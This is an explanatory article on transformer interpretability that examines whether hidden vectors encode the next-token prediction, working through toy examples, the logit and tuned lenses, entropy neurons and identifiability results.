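# Does a Transformer's Hidden Vector Encode the Token It Will Predict?

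## The vectors inside a transformer and the claim about what they encode

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which text passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for every position in the text. The model turns the final layer's vector into its prediction, so that vector's role is clear. The vectors from earlier layers are harder to interpret, because they carry whatever the model has computed so far and no engineer assigned a meaning to any number in them. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) have spent years looking for ways to read them.

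The proposal that a hidden vector's meaning is just the word the model will predict combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. The reasoning behind it is that training adjusts a language model to predict the next piece of text, so presumably every layer contributes to that prediction, and the vector is a draft of it, rough in the early layers and nearly finished in the late ones. Separating the claims takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

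### From text to probabilities

Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A real tokenizer may well split "Eiffel" into pieces, but this example treats each of the five words as one token.

Each token then becomes a vector. The model looks it up in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers per token; in the largest GPT-2 a row has 1,600 numbers. The row for "in" is the same in every text, whatever came before it. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the position.)

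Next come the layers, 48 of them in that model, and each has two parts. The attention part computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mix of information from their vectors. Information moves between positions only in this step, so it is how the vector at "in" can come to hold anything about the Eiffel Tower. The feed-forward part works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write for layer $l$ and position $i$ as

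$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\leq i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at all positions up to $i$. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. The hidden vector after a given layer is the value of the sum at that point, meaning the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added.

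After the last layer the model normalises the vector. In the older recipe it subtracts the average of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; many newer models skip the subtraction. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. (Some papers turn the matrix on its side and speak of columns.) Multiplying a token's row with the vector, number by number, and summing gives that token's score, its logit. A function named softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

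$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The model outputs the next-token distribution, a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### A case small enough to do by hand

In a simplified model with a vocabulary of three tokens, vectors of two numbers and no normalisation, the unembedding rows might be (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, 0) for "the". If the final vector at "in" is (2, 1), the logit for "Paris" is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, for "Rome" it is 1, and for "the" it is −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

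Now suppose the vector reached (2, 1) in stages. The embedding of "in" is (−1, 0), the first layer adds (1, 1), and the second adds (2, 0). Since every stage is a plain vector of two numbers, nothing prevents an observer from multiplying the intermediate sums by the unembedding matrix too:

| Stage | Vector | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
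| After layer 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The leading token goes from "the" to "Rome" to "Paris". "The" is a reasonable guess from the word "in" alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could do no better than this kind of guess, since its optimum is to reproduce how often each token follows each other token. "Rome" is closer because it is a city. The sequence looks like a guess being revised. It is this neat because of the numbers chosen for the toy example, but the whole claim comes from the idea that real hidden vectors behave the same way.

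Because the vectors are added together, the final score can also be split into a contribution from each one. The logit of "Paris" is the sum of −1 from the embedding, 1 from the first layer and 2 from the second. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) starts from the same identity for a full-sized model. The last vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs, and a token's logit is that sum multiplied by the token's unembedding vector. Normalisation makes the split harder to calculate, but still possible.

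### Every position has a next token of its own

The example followed the vector at "in", but the model makes a prediction at all five positions at once. It turns the vector at "The" into a distribution over what might follow "The", the vector at "Eiffel" into a distribution over what might follow "The Eiffel", and so on. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes out a separate residual stream, logits and distribution for each position. Training reduces the error across all of these predictions. During generation only the last one matters, because the text already contains the tokens that follow the earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that the last position is also the only one with access to the entire input, since each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

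The model also uses the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at "Tower" is used to predict its own next token, "is", but it is also one of the places from which attention at "in" can get the information that the tower is in Paris. Predicting "is" doesn't require any information about France, so a vector may hold information that its own prediction doesn't need. After the last layer, a standard transformer has no further attention step that could read the vector, so only the first use remains. Vectors after the last layer may therefore be a poor guide to those in earlier layers.

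When people say that a vector encodes the token the model will predict, they usually mean the most probable token. This can differ from the token the program draws and from the token that really comes next in an existing text. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.72 and "Rome" 0.27, a program that draws at random from these probabilities will output "Rome" about one time in four. And an existing text may continue with another word, such as "France".

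Current models keep this overall plan at a larger scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But it carries four parallel streams at each position instead of a single running sum. Each layer takes a weighted mix of the four as its input and distributes its output back over them. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from Moonshot, uses what Moonshot calls attention residuals, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). The input to each part of a layer is a mixture of earlier outputs with learned weights, whereas a standard transformer adds them equally. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this scheme in general form. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability techniques tacitly assume one stream and do not carry over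 directly to models with several. The claim about next tokens doesn't carry over directly either, because in its usual form it assumes one running sum.

### "Thinks in predictive space"

The claim became popular through a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). The post applied the last step of GPT-2 to vectors from the middle of the network, as the table above does for the toy model, and named this readout the logit lens. Nostalgebraist concluded, speculatively, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", meaning that it immediately converts its inputs into predicted outputs and then refines those guesses in light of other guesses.

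The argument behind the slogan is that a transformer has a limited number of layers in which to turn the vector at each position from a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one. The more layers in which the vector still resembles the current token, the fewer remain for the conversion. The model might well move the vector into the space of outputs early and keep it there.

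The post calls the method a "lens" because it is one way among others to extract information, and nostalgebraist expected the vectors to hold further information that no list of token scores would reveal. The lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it." Later retellings tend to drop this caveat, which turns the slogan from a modest position into a theory of what hidden vectors are.

Versions of this idea are now taught to students. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the foundations unit of a university course on interpretability, presents as its key insight the idea that intermediate layers "encode evolving predictions that we can decode and inspect". The unit also teaches that such observations are not yet explanations, and has students design experiments to close the gap between the two.

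### The claim as an argument

Nostalgebraist did not lay the reasoning out formally. To get from the machinery to a conclusion about meaning, however, one needs something like these four premises:

1. The final hidden vector fixes the next-token distribution through a linear map.
2. Earlier hidden vectors use the same coordinates as the final one, or coordinates that a linear map converts into them.
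3. What a readout of this kind recovers is most of what a hidden vector holds, and most of what later layers use.
4. What a vector holds, and what later layers use it for, is its meaning.

If all four are true, the meaning of a hidden vector is, near enough, the next-token prediction that one can read from it.

In a linear map, every output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with weights that don't depend on the input. Multiplication by the unembedding matrix is a linear map, so premise 1 is close to a description of the architecture. It is slightly inaccurate because the hidden vector must first be normalised, which is not a linear step, and because the multiplication produces logits, which softmax then converts nonlinearly into probabilities.

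But nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees premise 2. In the toy example, the vector after layer 1 is (0, 1), which scores highest for "Rome". Imagine a second model that holds the same information at that stage but with the whole space rotated by a quarter turn, so that the vector is (−1, 0). Its next layer undoes the rotation before doing anything else, so the two models produce identical outputs. Yet the unembedding matrix gives "the" the top score for the rotated vector, and an observer would draw the wrong conclusion about what the vector encodes. Nostalgebraist raised this possibility and gave two reasons why training might avoid it. Each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for it to do is leave the coordinates alone. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to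 expect layers to share roughly the same coordinates, but experiments are needed to find out how closely. The second half of the premise allows for a fixed rotation or stretch between layers, which a suitable matrix could reverse.

Elhage and colleagues make the separate point that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Readouts would also stay the same, because the unembedding matrix would rotate too. The 412th number in a vector therefore need not mean anything by itself. Directions in the space get their roles from the matrices that write to them and read from them, and the unembedding matrix is only one of those.

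The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If the toy vectors had a third number, and all three unembedding rows had a zero in that place, the vector (2, 1, 5) would produce the same logits as (2, 1, 0), so no readout through the unembedding matrix could tell them apart. The 5 would be useless in the final vector, but in a middle layer it could encode anything, such as the fact that the sentence is about a building, for a later layer to use or a later position to fetch. Elhage and colleagues give structural reasons to expect such content. The embedding and unembedding matrices interact mainly with a fairly small share of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for layers to store other things. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate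 regions of the stream without interfering with one another.

The first two premises require only that a readout exists, while premise 3 requires that it leave out little of what is in the vector. Good readouts therefore do not by themselves support premise 3. A researcher could find a sensible next-token guess in every vector of every layer and still know nothing about how much else the vectors contain.

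Premise 4 is philosophical. Someone could accept the other three premises and still deny that a list of numbers means anything, or hold that its meaning depends on the things in the world that caused it as well as on its later use. We can't decide between these theories of meaning by measuring the model alone.

### Stronger and weaker versions

The strong version of the claim is that every hidden vector means its next token. It has to exclude the initial embeddings, because the lookup step gives "in" the same vector before "Paris" as before "1987". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from July 2026, likewise describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. The strong version therefore applies only to vectors that at least one layer has changed, and it requires premises 2 and 3 to hold for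 them at all depths.

A weaker version of the claim is that only late vectors encode the next token, while earlier ones hold material from which the model has yet to build a prediction. This version requires shared coordinates only near the top of the stack, where they are most plausible because few layers remain that could change anything. It is still a substantial claim if "late" covers the upper half of the network, but it adds little to premise 1 if "late" covers only the last two layers.

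Another weaker version of the claim drops the word "most" from premise 3. A hidden vector may contain a next-token guess alongside other content, such as the part of speech of the current word or the number of characters in a line. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists both among the things that models represent. The table of drafts could then be accurate, but the guess would be only part of the vector's meaning. Nostalgebraist's own caveat suggests this version.

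A third way to weaken the claim is to say that the vector encodes a distribution over tokens rather than a single token, which leaves open how much of the vector does the encoding. In the toy case, (2, 1) puts "Paris" first, but it also gives "Rome" a better than one in four chance and all but rules out "the". A vector of (2, −3) would also put "Paris" first while ruling out "Rome". Saying that both vectors encode "Paris" would miss this difference. Nostalgebraist made the same correction in the original post, first writing that the token at position $i$ should turn into the token at $i+1$, then adding that it would be more accurate to speak of a distribution over that token. One can combine this correction with either of the other weakenings or make it the only change to the strong version.

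### Telling what a vector holds from what the model uses

Premise 3 covers both what a vector holds and what later layers use, and researchers test each with a different tool. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to recover some property from hidden vectors alone, such as whether the text is about France. If it succeeds on vectors it wasn't trained on, the vectors hold information about that property in a form the probe can extract. In an intervention, a researcher changes a hidden vector partway through a run, perhaps by replacing it with the corresponding vector from a sentence about the Colosseum, and then runs the remaining layers. If the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome" as expected, later layers use what the researcher changed.

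The distinction matters because a vector can contain information that the model doesn't use. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a highly accurate probe shows a correlation between vectors and labels but gives no evidence that the model relies on the information. A flexible probe may even learn the task on its own, so careful studies also train one on scrambled labels for comparison. Ferrando and colleagues add that the unembedding matrix can be regarded as a probe with one class for each token in the vocabulary. A word produced by applying the matrix to a middle-layer vector is therefore evidence about what the vector holds, but not yet about what the model does with it.

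Interventions can also be misleading. Overwriting a vector with zeros or random noise can push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Later components sometimes compensate for the damage, so a part of the vector that the model relies on can appear to make no difference.

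## What the final vector fixes about the next token

The safest part of the argument is Premise 1, that the final hidden vector determines the next-token distribution through a linear map. But saying that the vector encodes the token is a very different claim about how much of the vector the prediction accounts for.

### What it means to point towards "Paris"

Write $h$ for the final vector after normalisation and $w_t$ for token $t$'s row in the unembedding matrix. The token's logit is the inner product of the two:

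$$z_t = w_t \cdot h = \lVert w_t \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between them. The formula predates GPT-2: *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) uses it for recurrent networks, an earlier kind of language model. A row that lies in nearly the same direction as $h$ tends to get a high logit, so people describe a vector as "pointing towards Paris".

The length of the row also matters. In the toy model, $h$ is (2, 1) and the row for "Paris" is (1, 0). If the row for "Rome" were (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), "Rome" would score higher than "Paris", 3 to 2, even though $h$ lies about 27 degrees from the "Paris" row and 63 degrees from the "Rome" row.

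Nor does a single logit determine a probability. Softmax gives the same result if one adds the same constant to every logit, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, illustrate. Only differences between logits count:

$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h.$$

Subtracting (3, 0) from every row of the original toy matrix changes the rows to (−2, 0) for "Paris", (−3, 1) for "Rome" and (−4, 0) for "the", and the logits to −4, −5 and −8. The vector now points away from all three rows, yet "Paris" still has a probability of 0.72. So "pointing towards Paris" is exact only as a set of comparisons. The vector lies further along $w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$ than it would if the two tokens were tied, and the same is true for every other competitor.

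### The top token, a short list and the full distribution

The final vector might encode the top token, a short list of likely tokens or the whole distribution. The top token constrains the vector very little. In the toy model, "Paris" is the top token whenever the vector's first number is positive and larger than the second, which covers a wedge of 135 degrees, or three eighths of all directions. In GPT-2 Small, naming one of the 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16 bits, while the vector's 768 numbers take up 12,288 bits if each is stored in 16.

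The full distribution, by contrast, pins the vector down almost completely. In the toy model, the log-ratio of "Paris" to "Rome" is 1 and that of "Paris" to "the" is 4. Inserting the rows into the formula above gives

$$h_1 - h_2 = 1, \qquad 2h_1 = 4,$$

so $h$ must be (2, 1). The same method works for GPT-2 Small. One takes 769 tokens, compares one of them with each of the others, and solves 768 equations for 768 unknowns. This needs 768 row differences that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With a vocabulary 65 times as large as the vector, such a set is normally easy to find.

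Finlayson and colleagues used this to extract information from commercial models. If a model's vectors have $d$ numbers, its logits always lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of the space of all conceivable logit lists. An outsider who has collected enough outputs to map that subspace can calculate all the next-token probabilities from $d$ of them. The outsider can also infer the vector's size from the number of dimensions, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated at 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

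The subspace also limits what a model can express. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* considers a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the rank of this table (the number of independent dimensions in it) exceeds $d + 1$, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context, but it can still get the top token right. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that two dimensions are enough to put the right token first and match its probability as closely as one likes. If the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix lie at different points on a circle, a vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the vector pushes the token's probability towards 1. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Basri and Jacobs that the constraint doesn't restrict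 the top few logits either, for lists of reasonable length. The limit therefore applies mainly to the combined pattern of probabilities across thousands of unlikely tokens.

### What the unlikely tokens carry

If the distribution nearly determines the final vector, the distribution should also carry information that has nothing to do with the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple tested this with three models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object. One set of pictures showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes, and the question might be whether there was a blue cylinder. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from different parts of the model's computation, and tested the probes on pictures they hadn't seen.

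One source was the hidden vector at the position where the model produces its answer. Another was the tuned lens, which passes each layer's vector through a trained map and then the unembedding matrix to get provisional logits. The researchers recorded how the scores for "Yes" and "No" changed from layer to layer. The last was the final logits, first for "Yes" and "No" alone, then with other high-scoring tokens added in multiples of the model's layer count (given as 33 to 41). The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns give accuracy averaged over the classes, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

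| What the probe received | Colour of the object | Its shape | Its size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden vector, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No", all layers | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, 2 per layer | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
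| Final logits, 15 per layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The two logits that settle the answer contain almost no information about the object's colour, but a few dozen more contain as much as the best hidden vector. The probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention, such as the cylinder's size, though less accurately than those it did. Some information about the rest of the scene also survived, though less well. A second set of images consisted of ordinary photographs. When the question was about something other than a person, the probes detected whether a person was present with an accuracy of 0.94 from the hidden vector, 0.50 (chance) from the "Yes" and "No" logits, and 0.92 from 13 logits per layer.

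The leak doesn't require access to all these logits. Many commercial services show only the 20 highest for each answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this restriction, the probes still identified the colour with an accuracy of up to 0.48, four times the baseline.

The hidden-vector figures come from the best layer, usually an intermediate one, but the last layer typically did about as well. So a vector that leads the model to output "Yes" can also encode the object's colour, shape and size, which one couldn't work out from the word "Yes". The final vector does encode a next-token distribution that holds most of the same facts, so one could defend the claim by counting the whole distribution as the prediction. But that stretches the word "prediction" and makes the claim much less informative. The extra facts are in the scores of tokens other than "Yes" and "No", and according to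 the researchers, they don't in practice change the probability of either answer.

### Directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores

The vector can't be recovered from the distribution if the unembedding matrix has a blind direction, meaning one along which the vector can change without changing the logits. The third number in the extended toy model is an example, since (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) produce the same logits.

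An exactly blind direction is unlikely in a real model, because all 50,257 rows would need to have the same inner product with it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) argues that rows which start from random values and change gradually in training have essentially no chance of lining up this way. But training can produce directions that are almost blind. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues looked for them in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) using a singular value decomposition, which splits the space into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix stretches each one. In GPT-2 Small, the stretch drops sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions, leaving about a dozen that hardly affect the logits.

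Oddly, the model writes to these near-blind directions a lot. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied a few neurons in the last layer whose fixed vectors are unusually long but lie almost entirely in the near-blind directions. Weight decay should have shrunk these vectors if the neurons did nothing.

The toy model has so far left out normalisation. Many newer models divide each vector by the root mean square of its numbers. If the toy model does the same, (2, 1, 0) becomes roughly (1.55, 0.77, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.66, "Rome" 0.31 and "the" 0.03. The vector (2, 1, 5) is longer, so normalisation shrinks it more, to (0.63, 0.32, 1.58), and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.36 and 0.14. The tokens rank in the same order, but the model is less confident. Changing the 5 to −5 would still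 not change the probabilities.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron's activity at its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is) it removed much of the change in error, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

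Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small reads the same 100 tokens twice in a row, its predictions become very confident during the repeat. Capping one entropy neuron's activation at its first-pass average lowered the entropy of those predictions by up to 70 percent. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

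Removing the normalisation should disable the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons no longer have any effect in a version of GPT-2 Medium that replaces LayerNorm, its normalisation step, with a linear one. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy less well. Retraining may explain some of the neurons' lost influence, because they also weakened in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

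Besides adjusting confidence, entropy neurons can change which token the model predicts. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) gave five models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Fixing the entropy neurons at their average values changed whether the answer came from memory, from the prompt or from neither in 0.1 to 1 percent of cases. The effect was small, but in every model it was larger than that of at least 90 percent of random sets of neurons. One reason for the effect is that the directions these neurons write to still slightly affect the token scores. Another is that some models add a learned shift after rescaling the vector. Shortening the vector gives the shift more relative influence, which can change the order of the tokens.

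The number of directions that count as near-blind depends on the cutoff. Tighidet and colleagues count 40 of 768 in GPT-2 (about 5 percent) and 96 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B (about 2 percent). *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons can't explain why confidence differs between the two.

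Still, the nonlinear normalisation step matters for premise 1 because through it entropy neurons can determine how spread out the next-token probabilities are, even though multiplying their output by the unembedding matrix gives almost zero. A researcher who looked only at that product would wrongly conclude that the neurons did almost nothing.

Blind directions could matter for another reason in models that feed a hidden vector back in as their next input without first turning it into a token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) constructs a case in which one part of the vector contains everything needed for the best possible next-token prediction, while another part drifts at random and the unembedding ignores it. The token predictions stay optimal, but if a one-step rule is applied repeatedly to forecast the whole vector, the expected squared error grows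 with every step and is eight times as large after eight steps as after one. This is a mathematical construction, not a finding about a trained model, but it proves that optimal next-token prediction puts no limit on what the ignored part contains.

### Changing the coordinates

Even the part of the vector that the unembedding reads has no fixed form. Take any invertible matrix $G$, multiply the normalised vector by it, and multiply the unembedding matrix $U$ by its inverse:

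$$h' = Gh, \qquad U' = UG^{-1}, \qquad U'h' = UG^{-1}Gh = Uh.$$

The logits are identical, so every prediction is too. Hong states this as a theorem and concludes that rescaling the vectors to make them look more regular doesn't improve a model's predictions if the unembedding changes to match.

In the toy model, let $G$ add the second number to the first. The vector (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and the rows become (1, −1) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, 1) for "the". The logits are still 2, 1 and −2, but the angle between the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" changes from 90 to 135 degrees. Rotations, which Elhage and colleagues consider, would have preserved that angle. An arbitrary $G$ preserves neither angles nor lengths, so we can't use predictions alone to give meaning to a single number in the vector or to the angle between two tokens' rows. The inner product of the vector with each row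 stays the same, and therefore so does every comparison between tokens.

A real architecture has less freedom than this. Its normalisation step forces the outputs into a particular shape, which most choices of $G$ would distort, so a trained model can't use every set of coordinates that would give the same predictions. The coordinates it does use may have regularities that come from the architecture or the training method and aren't needed for the predictions.

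### When equal predictions imply related vectors

Changing coordinates is one way for two models to make the same predictions from different vectors. Roeder and colleagues prove that under a condition they call diversity it is the only way, at least for the final vectors. Suppose two models use vectors of $d$ numbers and give the same distribution for every text $x$. Then all their log-ratios agree, so for any tokens $a$ and $b$

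$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot h(x) = (w'_a - w'_b) \cdot h'(x).$$

Choose $d$ pairs of tokens, and put the row differences side by side as the columns of two square matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The equations combine into $L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$h'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top h(x) = A\,h(x),$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every text. Diversity means that $d$ suitable pairs exist, which takes at least $d + 1$ tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary is far larger than that.

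*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that don't meet the condition, including pairs whose vectors differ in size. It shows that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that contribute to the inner products, together with a matching map for the rows. The remaining parts can differ in any way. In the toy model whose third number doesn't affect predictions, one version might store the sentence's length there and another the square of that length.

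Both theorems assume exactly equal predictions on every text, which no two separately trained models achieve. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee a linear map between two models' vectors, if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that weights each token by its probability. They take one model and build another by swapping the rows between tokens and moving the vectors along with them. Each vector still gives the same token the highest probability, but the runners-up are different. If all the rows then get longer, both models give almost all the probability to their shared top token, and the divergence falls towards zero. The vectors themselves don't change, so there is still no linear map between the two sets.

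The proof works because agreement on the top token constrains the vector so little. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that showed this kind of mismatch despite similar accuracy. Language models may be less prone to it, because most texts have several plausible continuations and the models have to agree on the probabilities of all of them. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure of how close two models' predictions are, which weights differences among unlikely tokens as heavily as differences among likely ones. If two models are close by that measure, their vectors must be nearly linearly related.

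Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align the vectors of each pair of models. The last layers matched much better than any of the three earlier layers they tried. That fits the theorem, which applies only to the vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Two models could agree on every prediction and still have unrelated vectors in their middle layers.

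## Whether middle-layer vectors are early versions of the prediction

Premise 2 is that earlier hidden vectors use the same coordinates as the final one, or coordinates that a linear map can convert to those. Testing this requires experiments on the middle layers. Most of these experiments apply the model's last step directly to a middle-layer vector and check whether the output makes sense.

### The logit lens

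Write $x^\ell$ for the hidden vector after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to it, $N$ for the final normalisation and $U$ for the unembedding matrix. In a model with $L$ layers, the logits are

$$z = U\,N\!\left(x^\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\right).$$

The logit lens drops the sum:

$$z^{(\ell)} = U\,N(x^\ell).$$

Applying the lens to a middle-layer vector assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, as Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* In the toy model, the lens reads the vector (0, 1) after layer 1 as "Rome" because it leaves out the (2, 0) that layer 2 adds. The lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer, which is informative only if the early layers already use the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix.

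In the 48-layer GPT-2, middle-layer vectors seemed to be early versions of the prediction. *interpreting GPT* ran the model on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the middle layers favoured "oreceptor", and later ones changed this to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" and later a comma, although the real text continues with "billion". Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense such as "Garland". The layers after them gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. In most cases, the final prediction already ranked near the top by the middle of the network.

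The input token, however, disappeared from the readout almost immediately. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to a raw embedding mostly gives back the input token. After one layer, the lens output was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. This was odd because the reasons for expecting shared coordinates, that layers add to their input and that weight decay favours small changes, suggest a gradual change from input to output. Nostalgebraist had expected early layers to look like the input and late layers like the output, with the switch somewhere in the middle.

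Part of the jump came from how the post measured it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, and the jump became much smaller when measured from the input instead of the output, as commenters suggested. The input token often stayed in the top few hundred or few thousand of the 50,257 tokens, which is low for a prediction but much higher than it would be if the model had discarded the token.

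In one of the post's examples, the prompt mentioned that people sometimes use "plasma" for a state of matter, then began a second sentence in which the word was due to come up again. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens didn't show it until the last few layers, even though "when people say" comes before it both times. The model must have kept a usable record of the first "plasma" somewhere. The token did hold an unusually high rank through the layers at the position where it first occurred, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. The guess didn't fit every case, since "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract weren't preserved nearly as well.

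### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout helped only partly. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, unlike in GPT-2.

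The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over a large amount of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's actual output. If the middle-layer vectors were early versions of the prediction, the two averages should roughly agree, because a consistent tendency to overrate the same words would be easy to correct in advance. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

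Belrose and colleagues point to two causes. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out would give the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it never normally receives. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. A few dimensions have very large values at some layers and not at others, and even after removing these, the way the numbers in a vector vary together changes steadily with depth. This drift is a milder version of the quarter turn in the toy model.

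So the simpler part of premise 2, that all layers share the final layer's coordinates, is roughly true of GPT-2 but false of several other models.

### The tuned lens

The other half allows a linear conversion. Belrose and colleagues trained one for each layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = U\,N(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates, and the constant $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Together they form an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. Training starts from the identity map, which is the plain logit lens, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the output as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. The model stays frozen. The target is the model's prediction, right or wrong, so training does not reward the map for learning the correct answers independently.

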